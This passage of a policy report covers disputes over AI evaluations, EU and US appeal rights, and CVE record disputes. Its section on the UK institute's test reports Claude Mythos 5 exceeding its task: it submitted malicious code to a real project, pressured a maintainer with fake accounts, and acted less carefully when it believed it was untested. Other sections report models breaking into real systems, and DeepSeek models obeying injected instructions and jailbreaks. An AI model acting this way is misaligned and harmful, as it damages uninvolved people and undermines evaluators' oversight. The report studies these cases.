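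Developers can also respond to criticism by changing the work that the evaluator criticised. In May, METR (2026) published its review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It found that a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model was too small and poorly framed, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

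Anthropic planned to revise its report in response, so METR wrote a second review that took the expected changes into account. METR published both reviews, recommended the original to readers and explained the differences in an appendix. This is a good way to handle a correction because Anthropic got credit for its changes and readers could still see what it had first claimed. In an earlier exchange, both sides revised their texts before METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

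The second May review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), also had a gap. METR noted that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal tests of research skill and internal monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

By November, METR and Anthropic disagreed about an interpretation. METR again accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models, as of 15 July, was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. The public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private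 version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions fit 1.97, so no rerun or log could settle the disagreement. METR's contract allowed it to publish its objection, but readers had to choose between the two descriptions without most of the underlying evidence.

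### The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the test, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the model ran without the filters that block hacking requests in Anthropic's general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. For example, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found that no harm resulted.

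The institute published its findings on 4 August. Anthropic first answered in substance on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which also covered three other incidents. The company attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On 23 October it published its full assessment, based on the transcripts of the nine runs, alongside a second report from the institute. Anthropic therefore had the evidence and a chance to publish its answer at the same time as the evaluator, which few developers get.

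Anthropic described the test conditions but still called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It could instead have disputed the test, on the grounds that no ordinary customer gets the model with its filters off and that an institute that leaves a hacking test connected to the internet is partly to blame for what follows.

Another possible defence was that the model had believed the incident was a simulation. The institute tested this by replaying the scenario in its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes it harder to know how they would behave outside a test.

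The institute kept its finding but no longer provides internet access by default in its hacking tests. A developer that accepts a finding can still object to how the evaluator ran the test, and that objection would have had merit here.

Anthropic handled the other three incidents less well. In those, Claude models broke into real computer systems after an evaluation partner mistakenly connected a test meant to be closed to the internet. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later walked the letter back and that Amodei, answering a critic, agreed it could have been handled better. The misconfiguration explained how the models reached the internet, but not why they then broke into other people's systems.

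Anthropic also found a fourth break-in, from January 2026, while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that this search had missed the set containing the fourth. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

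### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had none of these opportunities when CAISI evaluated its models in September 2025. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that define a trained model, so anyone can download and run them. CAISI could therefore test the models without an agreement with DeepSeek, which had no part in the process.

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found the Chinese models behind on most measures, with the most damaging results in security. When attackers hid instructions in the material an agent was working on, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on leading American models. With a common trick for getting around safety training, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests,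 compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

DeepSeek could have raised several of the objections that Larch raised against Weir. A company that hosts a model can add filters around it, and a test of downloaded weights leaves those filters out. CAISI also had an institutional interest in the result because it is part of the US Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the evaluation as proof of American dominance. Neither objection shows that the figures are wrong, but DeepSeek could raise them only after publication, when readers had already seen the headline.

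DeepSeek's open weights gave it one advantage over Anthropic, which is that any researcher can rerun the public benchmarks on the same models and publish a different result without permission from DeepSeek or CAISI. Nobody outside CAISI can rerun the benchmarks it built and kept private.

### Saying nothing

After an evaluator publishes its results, a developer can respond to them, act on them or ignore them. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, suggests that developers seldom respond in a way the public can trace. The researchers extracted 1,120 separate findings about advanced models from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026.

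The researchers then narrowed the list to 211 adverse findings, each of which concerned an identifiable model or developer and described a possible hazard of a kind that developers' own safety policies recognise. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each of the 179, they looked for a public record of a specific and proportionate response that the company had explicitly linked to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. They found none for 154, or 86 per cent. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

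The 86 per cent figure may include findings that companies acted on or disputed. A developer may fix a flaw without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator, and the study would count both as no response. It would also count a detailed public rebuttal as no response, because a rebuttal is not a mitigation. Some of the 154 findings may have been wrong, and the developer may have been right not to change its model.

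Still, the figures help explain why formal disputes are rare. An adverse finding that requires no action causes a developer some embarrassment, and a public objection would draw more attention to it. Larch has a reason to object because its customers read Weir's label before they buy. The Belfer Center researchers compare AI evaluation with the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and conclude that formal rules for access, response, repair and follow-up would make companies respond more consistently. Such rules would also make adverse findings more consequential for developers, who would then have much more reason to contest them.

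## What rights of appeal do AI laws and proposed audit schemes give developers?

The European Union's AI Act gives some developers a legal right to contest a verdict. The details differ for products that need a certificate, general-purpose models, and applications run by the company that built the underlying model. Larch's email agent probably falls into none of these groups. Weir is a private company running a test that no law requires, so if Weir refuses to change its label, Larch can rely only on its contract and ordinary business law.

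### Certificates for high-risk systems

The AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including many used in hiring, policing and medicine. Most developers of these systems can check their own compliance. But some systems, mainly those that identify people by biometric traits and those inside products such as medical devices, may need a certificate from a notified body, a testing organisation that a national authority has approved.

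Article 44 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *AI Act Service Desk*, sets the rules for these certificates. A certificate lasts for up to four or five years, depending on the type of system. If the notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate and give reasons, unless the developer fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The article's only provision on disputes is its final sentence, under which an appeal procedure "shall be available".

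That sentence leaves open who must set up the procedure, who decides the appeal and how long the decision may take. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, is slightly clearer because it makes member states responsible for ensuring that an appeal procedure exists (Springflod, *Article 48 Appeal against decisions of notified bodies*, 2024). A developer that finds no procedure therefore knows which government to complain to.

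In practice, many notified bodies will probably hear appeals themselves. ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products, already requires them to have an appeals process in which people who took no part in the original decision make or approve the ruling. Those people might still be colleagues of the person who failed the developer's product.

Article 44 doesn't set a certificate's status during an appeal either. If a notified body withdraws a certificate, suspending the withdrawal during the appeal could keep the product on sale. Suspending a refusal wouldn't help a product that has never had a certificate, so a slow appeal would hurt developers of new products most.

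Each notified body must also tell the others which certificates it has refused, withdrawn, suspended or restricted, according to *Article 45*, part of the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act. This makes it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient evaluator. But the other bodies are also told about wrongful refusals, so a developer that wins its appeal will want the correction sent to every body that received the notice.

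Few developers need this appeal yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements that notified bodies check. These requirements will apply from December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amendments left Article 44 unchanged.

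### General-purpose models

General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their products. They don't need a certificate, but Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate them. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explains that the Commission can check whether a developer meets its legal obligations or a model poses systemic risks, and can appoint independent experts to do this. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

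The developer's basic rights come from Article 18, *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), of a 2019 product safety regulation. The AI Act applies them to general-purpose models in a provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. An authority must state the exact grounds for any measure, decision or order, and tell the company which legal remedies it has and when they expire. Except in urgent cases, it must also give the company at least ten working days to comment before acting.

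The European Commission later set more detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), they cover evaluations and the proceedings that can lead to a fine, and entered into force on 10 August 2026.

### One adverse finding, from test to court

Suppose a developer called Alder sells access to a large model, and the Commission suspects that the model's safeguards against helping hackers do not work. The Commission first issues a decision stating what access it needs and by when. It can demand the model's weights, its source code and the same access that Alder's employees have. It can also order Alder to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. This keeps the test items secret, but it leaves Alder without its own record of the test.

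If the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider whether the expert has had contracts with Alder or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months. Alder can object in writing that the expert lacks the required independence or skill. The Commission may end the appointment if Alder "manifestly and unequivocally" proves this in its objection. This demanding standard may be hard to meet if the evidence about the expert's other clients is private.

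The expert reports that the model wrote working attack code in 40 of 100 trials. Alder suspects that the expert accessed the model through a route that skips one of its filters. Under the Commission's rules, Alder has no right to check a draft of the report and cannot yet see the Commission's file. If the Commission takes no action on the report, Alder has no decision to challenge, even if customers learn what the report contains.

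The Commission can ask Alder to add safeguards, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Alder then has the rights in Article 18, including the ten working days for comment. If the Commission wants to fine Alder, it must first open proceedings and send its preliminary findings. Alder has at least 21 days to reply in writing. If it needs more time, it must ask before the deadline. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

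The reply can be up to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence. Alder could attach results from a rerun of the 100 trials with the filter in place. The rules do not provide for an oral hearing, so Alder cannot count on a chance to question the expert about the route used. The Commission itself reads the reply, so this stage is a reconsideration rather than an appeal.

Alder can see the file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents they cite, with other parties' business secrets removed. The fuller, unredacted file goes only to a small group of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom Alder hires and names in advance. They may not tell Alder what they read, so Alder's engineers, who know the filters best, may never see the record that would prove their point. The outside advisers have one week after receiving access to ask for versions that Alder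 can read.

Even those advisers cannot see internal documents of the Commission and its scientific panel. The rules do not specify whether test items, logs or a grader's marking guide count as internal documents. They also do not give Alder a right to have the test rerun. Alder could argue that it needs the logs to exercise its right to be heard, but it would have to persuade the Commission, and perhaps later a court.

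If the Commission fines Alder, Alder can appeal to the EU's courts in Luxembourg, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This is the first stage at which someone outside the Commission decides the case. On complex technical questions, those courts usually ask whether the authority made a manifest error. They might well annul a decision that ignored Alder's evidence about the filter, but would be less likely to choose between two reasonable ways of designing the test.

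Going to court doesn't suspend the Commission's decision, although Alder can ask the court to suspend it. Alder also can't avoid a fine by drawing out the case, because the Commission's time limit for imposing one, normally five years, is paused while the courts consider its decision.

In urgent cases, the Commission can act before opening proceedings. If it sees a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, it can order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach. Article 18 allows an authority to skip the advance hearing in such a case, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. In that case, Alder would be heard only after its model had become unavailable.

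### Applications run by the model's developer

The July 2026 amendments created a separate procedure for many applications built by the same company as the underlying model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises these systems. Alder's chatbot would come under this procedure, while the rules above would still cover the model behind it.

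Before the AI Office finds that the chatbot breaks the law, it must send Alder preliminary findings and explain what measures it is considering. Alder again has the rights in Article 18. It can also offer commitments, such as adding a filter, and the Office can make them binding and close the case. A developer that doubts the finding may still offer commitments because this ends the case sooner, but then nobody rules on whether the test was right.

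Alder and the Office negotiate access to the file, and the Office sets the terms if they cannot agree. The Office must publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments. If a company has broken the rules, the Office can also recover the full cost of its enforcement work from it. As with models, the EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

If such an application needs a certificate, a notified body tests it on the Commission's behalf. The amendments do not specify whether a developer that fails the test should appeal under Article 44 or challenge the result in court as a decision of the Commission.

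### State and federal law in the United States

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Both laws rely mainly on developers' own disclosures rather than an outside evaluator's verdict, so developers have little to appeal. If a state's attorney general seeks a penalty for a breach, the developer can defend itself in court.

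Newer state laws involve outside evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* surveys laws and bills on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI companies or their products. It compares who would approve the evaluators, whom they would assess and for which risks. The notable provisions it describes include no right for a developer to appeal a finding.

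The lack of a right of appeal matters little in California, where SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets evaluators seek official designation but does not require developers to use them. It matters more in Connecticut, which passed a law in May setting up a pilot with up to five approved evaluators. A company that passes an evaluation there can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit, and a company that an evaluator wrongly fails would lose that benefit.

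Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. From 2028, its SB 315 will require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent annual audit of catastrophic risks. If a state agency acts on a bad audit, general administrative law may help the developer challenge the agency. But it may not help the developer challenge the audit itself, because a private auditor's opinion is not normally an agency decision. That opinion may harm the developer as soon as customers or investors learn of it.

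Two federal proposals would go further than most state laws. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require licensed evaluators to assess very large developers every six months. A dispute that lasted more than six months would still be open when the next assessment began, quite possibly of a different model. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. A developer that failed an assessment because the evaluator was careless could not sue for damages, so the lack of an appeal would matter even more.

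Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether verification organisations would be useful. An Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence for them, which the state could revoke if an organisation used outdated methods or lost its independence. Revoking the licence would not by itself correct the verdicts the organisation had already issued.

### Who would decide, and on what record

Three proposals for auditing AI companies cover disputes in more detail than these American laws appear to. The AI Assurance Lab at UMass Chan Medical School, which tests AI tools meant for people learning clinical medicine, is a small working example. The lab describes its process in *Reports, Remediation, and Reassessment*.

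| Scheme | Who decides | On what record | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | The auditor, then possibly an arbitrator | Draft findings and the company's recorded responses | The audit continues without significant delay |
| *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* | A neutral authority on access to information; uninvolved evaluators on findings | The relevant parts of the report and the company's reasons | Unresolved issues stay visible |
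| Bodkin and colleagues | An audit review board | Mainly the original meeting | Restrictions stay in force |
| AI Assurance Lab | The lab itself | Facts about the system and the test conditions | The report waits for the factual review |

*Frontier AI Auditing* mentions arbitration only as an example and does not say who would choose the arbitrator. The proposal for verification organisations separates two kinds of dispute. If a company refuses to hand over information, it must suggest an alternative, and an arbitration authority makes a final and binding decision. If the company disputes a technical finding, the question goes to one or more licensed evaluators who took no part in the original work.

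This division is sensible because deciding whether Alder must hand over its safety logs involves fairness and trade secrets, while deciding whether a grader misread a transcript takes someone who knows how to test models. The proposal adapts a British financial rule that lets a regulator require an expert review of a firm at the firm's expense. Under the proposal, a reserve in a shared fund would pay instead, so a company as small as Larch could afford a dispute.

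However, the second evaluator would only give an opinion, and the proposal does not say that the first evaluator must follow it. If the two disagree, the company may end up with a favourable opinion and an unfavourable verdict. The evaluators would also come from a small profession and might regularly review one another's work, which could make them reluctant to find fault.

Bodkin and colleagues propose that appeals go to a review board, which could be a regulator or a body that accredits auditors. If a company audits its own research, the board could be its internal oversight team. This would give staff a second opinion, but outsiders would have little reason to trust the ruling.

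The three proposals also differ in what evidence whoever decides the appeal may use. Bodkin and colleagues' board would rely mainly on the original audit meeting, because the audit is about what staff understood when they approved the work. That meeting is held at short notice, and staff must say when an answer depends on something they learned later. If the auditors asked a confusing question, though, the recording of the meeting will contain only a confused answer.

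That restriction makes less sense for a test of a model. If Weir has kept the exact version of Larch's agent that it tested, Larch cannot prepare it for a second attempt, and a rerun measures the same thing as the first test. Preparation is a risk only if Larch submits a newer version, which it may have trained on the disputed items.

*Frontier AI Auditing* would have auditors document their work well enough for another auditor to reproduce it, which would make reruns easier. It also favours writing down the measures and pass criteria before anyone sees the results. That record would answer one of Larch's questions, whether Weir chose its strict three-trial rule in advance. But the paper also advises companies not to look at or keep test inputs and outputs without the auditor's consent, so Larch might need Weir's permission to read the transcripts it wants to dispute.

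The proposal for verification organisations likewise has the evaluator record its plan before testing. If a company withholds information, the evaluator can report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, instead of passing the system. If the company fixes a fault, the evaluator retests the system and checks that the fix has not caused new problems.

At UMass Chan, developers can correct facts in a draft report, such as the version or configuration that the lab tested, but they cannot change the criteria or control the clinical ratings. A developer that disagrees with a rating cannot appeal to a separate body under this procedure, but it can improve its product and request more testing. The lab then decides whether a limited reassessment is enough. The two sides agree in writing on the scope, schedule and fee before the work begins.

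This design is reasonable for a small lab whose test has 25 scenarios. The lab states that its assessment is not a certification or an approval, so an unfair rating harms a developer less than a refused EU certificate would. But the reassessment judges the changed product, so it cannot show that the lab was wrong about the first version. A developer that was right about the first version may have to pay the same lab for another assessment.

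Whether a verdict stands during an appeal also matters more when its consequences are severe. Under the scheme from Bodkin and colleagues, a failed audit pauses the release of every system that depends on the work, and repeated failures can lead to a whole unit losing its permission to release. A slow appeal against a wrongful fail could therefore keep many systems on hold. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes flagging or downgrading a certification whenever the system changes in an important way, so a company that repaired a disputed fault could trigger another review before the first dispute ended.

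### The case for stronger rights, and the case against

Industry has argued for stronger rights mainly in response to the Commission's emergency powers. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, objected to the draft rule on interim measures in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026). It argued that the AI Act allows such orders only against AI systems, not general-purpose models, that an order against a model could disrupt many products built on it, and that the draft gave developers no right to a hearing. The Commission kept the power in the final text.

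The objection about hearings is only partly right. The interim-measures rule does not mention a hearing, but the AI Act separately gives model developers the rights in Article 18, including a prompt hearing after an urgent order. The objection about legal authority is stronger. The Act lets the Commission request that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, but a court would have to decide whether this also allows it to order either step urgently, before any proceedings begin.

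An order against a model can also affect products built on it, which is a good reason to get these decisions right. If Larch had built its agent on Alder's model, an order against Alder could shut Larch down too, although nobody had found anything wrong with Larch's product. But a dangerous model would also reach the public through those products. CCIA Europe warns that such orders could be technically unworkable for open-source models, since anyone may already have a copy. This could equally justify acting faster, before a model is released, because an order cannot recall the copies afterwards.

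Another argument for stronger rights is that independent review comes late. In the EU procedure for models, a court can intervene only after the Commission has chosen the expert, weighed objections to that expert, read the developer's reply and decided on the fine. A large company can withstand the wait for a judgment, but a small one may lose its customers before then.

One argument against strengthening only developers' appeal rights is that this would make wrongful fails easier to correct but would not help correct most wrongful passes. Under all three audit proposals, only the company or its staff can use the dispute procedures, and people harmed by a wrongful pass have no equivalent way to challenge it. The EU rules offset this slightly by letting a company that builds on the model comment before the Commission closes a case without a fine, if that company's complaint started the proceedings.

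Stronger appeal rights would also require qualified evaluators to hear the appeals. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes the pool of such evaluators as small and closely connected to the leading developers. Illinois will need auditors every year from 2028, and the FRONTIER AI Act would need them twice a year nationwide. Evaluators who are hearing appeals can't do first assessments, and it will be difficult to find evaluators with no ties to either side.

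Some improvements would be easy to make, however. Alder's complaint about the missing filter is a factual one about how the expert ran the test, and the UMass Chan lab invites developers to correct factual mistakes of this kind in a draft. If the Commission also invited corrections before relying on an expert's report, Alder could raise the problem at once instead of waiting for preliminary findings, and the Commission would keep full control of the conclusion.

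## How do software makers and researchers dispute entries in the CVE vulnerability list?

Few developers have yet had reason to use the appeal rights in the AI Act, but software makers have disputed published findings about their products for years. Many of these disputes concern the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalogue of known security flaws that companies around the world use to decide what to repair. An outsider can allege a flaw in a product, another organisation may decide whether to publish it, and customers act on the result. AI products can be listed too, since the rules forbid refusing an entry solely because of the type of technology.

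### Who issues a record, and what a false one costs

Each entry, called a CVE record, has an identifier (such as CVE-2025-12198), a description of the flaw, at least one affected product and a link to public evidence. Nearly 500 organisations, known as CVE Numbering Authorities or CNAs, can issue records. Many are software makers that issue records about their own products, and others are research groups, government response teams and vulnerability databases. If a product's maker isn't a CNA, a researcher can ask a "CNA of last resort" for a record. One of these is MITRE, an American non-profit that also handles the programme's administration.

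The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A bug that doesn't affect security doesn't qualify, and many disputes are about whether a bug does. If a CNA can't decide whether a bug is a vulnerability after a reasonable effort, it should issue the record so that people have a name for the issue and can discuss it. This rule means accepting some records for bugs that aren't vulnerabilities in order to miss fewer real ones.

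Most of the harm from a mistaken CVE entry falls on other people. curl, a free program for transferring data, comes with a software library that other products include. *a CVE dispute*, the project's account of a 2026 case, puts the number of installed copies at around thirty billion. Every new entry about curl makes security teams in many companies check their systems, and often install an update, whether or not the flaw is real. The project also has to answer questions from customers and database companies and publish an explanation of a flaw it says does not exist.

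### The dispute procedure

Organisations called Roots supervise the CNAs, and Top-Level Roots, which sit above the Roots, are responsible for whole branches of the hierarchy. Red Hat, for example, is the Root for several open-source projects and sends anyone who disagrees with its ruling to MITRE, its Top-Level Root. Most CNAs answer directly to MITRE rather than to a separate Root, according to GitHub's *How to request a change to a CVE record*.

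Suppose a vulnerability database issues a record alleging that Larch's email agent lets strangers read customers' data. Larch discovers that the reporter had logged in as the shop's owner, who is allowed to read it. The first version of the dispute policy, from the CVE Program (2022), laid out these steps:

1. Larch sends the database its reasons in writing, with evidence such as its engineers' findings.
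2. The database acknowledges the dispute in writing within three business days.
3. The database consults the people involved and decides within a further five business days. It can take longer if it tells both sides, but if the extension exceeds 15 business days, Larch can go to the Root.
4. If the database agrees with Larch, it changes the record. If it refuses, or makes a change that Larch considers inadequate, Larch can escalate.
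5. The Root and then the Top-Level Root repeat the same steps.
6. The Council of Roots, the highest level, chooses whether to take the case. If it declines, the Top-Level Root's decision is final.

The first four steps are a reconsideration, and the dispute becomes an appeal only if it is escalated. The researcher who reported the flaw can use the same procedure if a CNA refuses to issue a record, and so can third parties with a reasonable argument.

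Version 2.0 of the policy replaced this text on 2 July 2025, according to *CNA Rules* (2025), a page from VulDB, a vulnerability database that is itself a CNA. The new version kept the idea that a record can show both sides of an unresolved disagreement. Drafting took longer than planned, and in April the draft went back to the working group after comments from one member of the CVE Board (2025), which oversees the programme. The version put to a vote came with three new glossary entries, according to CVE Board minutes.

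### Disputed or rejected

A successful dispute can end in either rejection or a DISPUTED tag. Rejection withdraws the record, and the CNA must explain why. Common reasons are that the vulnerability does not exist or that another record already covers it. A DISPUTED tag leaves the record published and adds an explanation of the disagreement. The CVE Program's podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags* describes "rejected" as a state of the record and "disputed" as a tag, which can be temporary or indefinite.

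Under the 2022 policy, the tag was meant for cases where a reporter and a software maker contradicted each other and there wasn't enough evidence to tell who was right, or where the objection was valid but the CNA would not change the record. A CNA of last resort would add the tag only after the escalation had finished. Until then, a contested record could stay on the list without a warning to readers.

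The tag works well for a reader who studies both explanations, but less well for a company whose software scans thousands of records and reports each match as a problem. Pedro Sampaio of Red Hat complained on a security mailing list in November 2025 that disputes often stay open forever and that most users of the records have no clear way to tell how seriously to take them. The CVE Board (2025) had discussed the same problem a month earlier. Some members wanted a group with several perspectives to make final decisions on permanently disputed records. Others preferred to show both views and let each user judge, since the same bug can matter in one company's systems and not in another's.

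Both suggestions have merit, but they suit different disputes. A panel can establish whether Larch's reporter had used the owner's account, but it can't give one answer to whether a risky default setting is a vulnerability if some customers always change it. In another discussion, the CVE Board considered using one marker for whether anyone has validated a flaw and another for whether anyone disputes it. That would help readers more than the present tag, which covers both careful objections to well-tested findings and brief objections to findings nobody has tested.

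### curl's fight to remove a record

The curl project's best-known dispute began in 2023, over CVE-2020-19909. The record concerned an option that sets how long curl waits before retrying a failed download. If a user entered an extremely large number, the calculation overflowed and curl waited for less time than requested. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, agreed that this was a bug but denied that it threatened security. He asked for the record to be removed, but MITRE refused. The record stayed on the list with a DISPUTED tag, and curl had to publish documentation explaining why the bug was not a vulnerability.

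That experience helped persuade the project to become a CNA in January 2024. An anonymous person had already requested CVE-2023-52071 from MITRE in late December, and the record became public on 30 January. curl again asked for a rejection, this time through Red Hat, its Root. MITRE replied that it thought the issue deserved an identifier, and that if it handed the record to curl and curl rejected it, the reporter would probably dispute the rejection and confuse the public.

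The risk of a second dispute is a poor reason to keep a wrong verdict, since almost any correction will disappoint someone. Stenberg also objected that curl had to prove its case, although nobody had made the reporter show how an attacker could use the bug. He thought the system was built to stop dishonest companies from silencing honest researchers, and that it failed when the reporter was careless. By 23 February MITRE had rejected the record after all, and Stenberg learned of this from a stranger in an online discussion.

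The curl project got a much quicker correction when it disputed a score instead of a record. In December 2024 it disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-11053, and rated it low. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which adds severity scores to CVE records, rated it critical, at 9.1 out of 10. Stenberg (2024) recounts in *Daniel's week* that he proposed a score of 5.3 at 15:42 on a Sunday, using the public website where CISA keeps its data. At 18:13 CISA lowered the score to 3.4.

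This correction bypassed the formal procedure. CISA's data was public, anyone could propose a specific change, and the agency could replace a single number without ruling on whether the flaw existed. Even so, the critical score had been public for four days, and news sites had repeated it. Stenberg expected few of them to publish the correction.

### Weak reports about dnsmasq and Kamailio

In autumn 2025 VulDB issued three records about dnsmasq, a program that many home routers use to look up internet addresses, and four about Kamailio, a server for internet phone calls. People on the oss-security mailing list, where open-source developers discuss vulnerabilities, doubted that any of the seven described a real flaw.

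Art Manion, a member of the CVE Board, asked VulDB to mark the dnsmasq records as disputed. VulDB went further and rejected all three records. According to VulDB's *Dispute* (2025), it tags an entry if the objection is reasonable and revokes it if the entry is entirely wrong. Manion's request succeeded although he didn't speak for dnsmasq. Such requests from outsiders are useful for small projects that may lack the time to defend themselves.

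The Kamailio developers didn't know about the records until they read about them on the mailing list. They then found that a message about the records had reached their security address. Johansson (2025) writes in *Questionable CVE's reported against dnsmasq* that the email was vague, did not mention Kamailio by name and had not come from VulDB's own server, so a core developer took it for spam and warned colleagues not to click the links. When they looked at the report later, they couldn't download the configuration files needed to reproduce the alleged flaw, and the error message was in a language that Johansson couldn't read.

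The right to dispute an entry is of little use to a project that mistakes the notice for an attack. Johansson wanted CNAs to contact projects directly, in a way the projects could verify. Under the programme's rules, a CNA should make a reasonable effort to notify the maker, but a CNA of last resort may skip this if it is short of resources and the maker isn't a CNA. The CVE Board (2025) had agreed that April to draft a rule requiring CNAs to read an open-source project's security policy before issuing a record. These policies often list behaviour that the project doesn't regard as a flaw, so reading them could prevent some disputes.

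Johansson attributed many weak reports to the rewards for making them. Some researchers want a record for their CV, and others hope for payment, though companies' own bounty programmes handle disputes over payment. A reporter can send a doubtful claim in minutes, and several volunteers may then spend days showing that it is wrong. Advances in AI have added to this work. MITRE (2026) blames them for much of the difficulty that everyone producing or using vulnerability data has had this year, and it plans to require better evidence in the initial request.

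Johansson blamed some companies as well as the reporters. He thought these companies dispute records just to protect their brand, so making disputes easier would also help companies that want to cast doubt on real flaws.

### How often disputes happen

Few records carry the tag, although loud complaints such as curl's suggest that disputes are common. Tod Beardsley, another CVE Board member, counted the tagged records in runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026) by working through the change history of the public list. The last column is calculated from his figures.

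| Year of record | All records | Tagged DISPUTED when counted | Rejected after a dispute | Share of disputed records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 126 | 17 | 12% |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 105 | 82 | 44% |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 120 | 18 | 13% |

Of the 2025 records, 120 were still tagged as disputed in January 2026 and another 18 had been removed from the list, so 138, or about one in 300, had been disputed at some point. Beardsley says about 85 per cent of disputed records stayed on the list, but that figure counts the 18 as part of the 120. His categories appear to be separate, which would make the figure 87 per cent.

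Beardsley does not explain why the 2024 figure is so high. Time alone can't be the reason, because objectors had even longer to contest the 2023 records. A single CNA could have produced the jump by withdrawing a few dozen disputed records at once. Without knowing who rejected the 82 records and why, we can't conclude that disputes worked better in 2024.

None of these percentages is an overturn rate. A record that keeps its tag may already be a partial win for the objector, since the list now shows the objection. An objection that ends in a quiet correction leaves no tag, and one that a CNA turns down may not leave one either. The counts also leave out researchers who wanted a record and never got one. The programme would have to publish how many disputes it receives before anyone could calculate an overturn rate. The CVE Board (2026) acknowledged in January that it handles disputes largely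 through email threads that are slow and hard to track.

Beardsley suggests three possible reasons why disputes are so rare. One is that the process is so tiresome that only very annoyed people use it. Good evidence supports this, including the Board's own description of the process. A critical study of the CVE system, covered by SecurityBrief, found that many maintainers just fix the reported bug because that takes less effort than contesting the record. Some makers also don't dispute a record because they don't know it exists, as in the Kamailio case.

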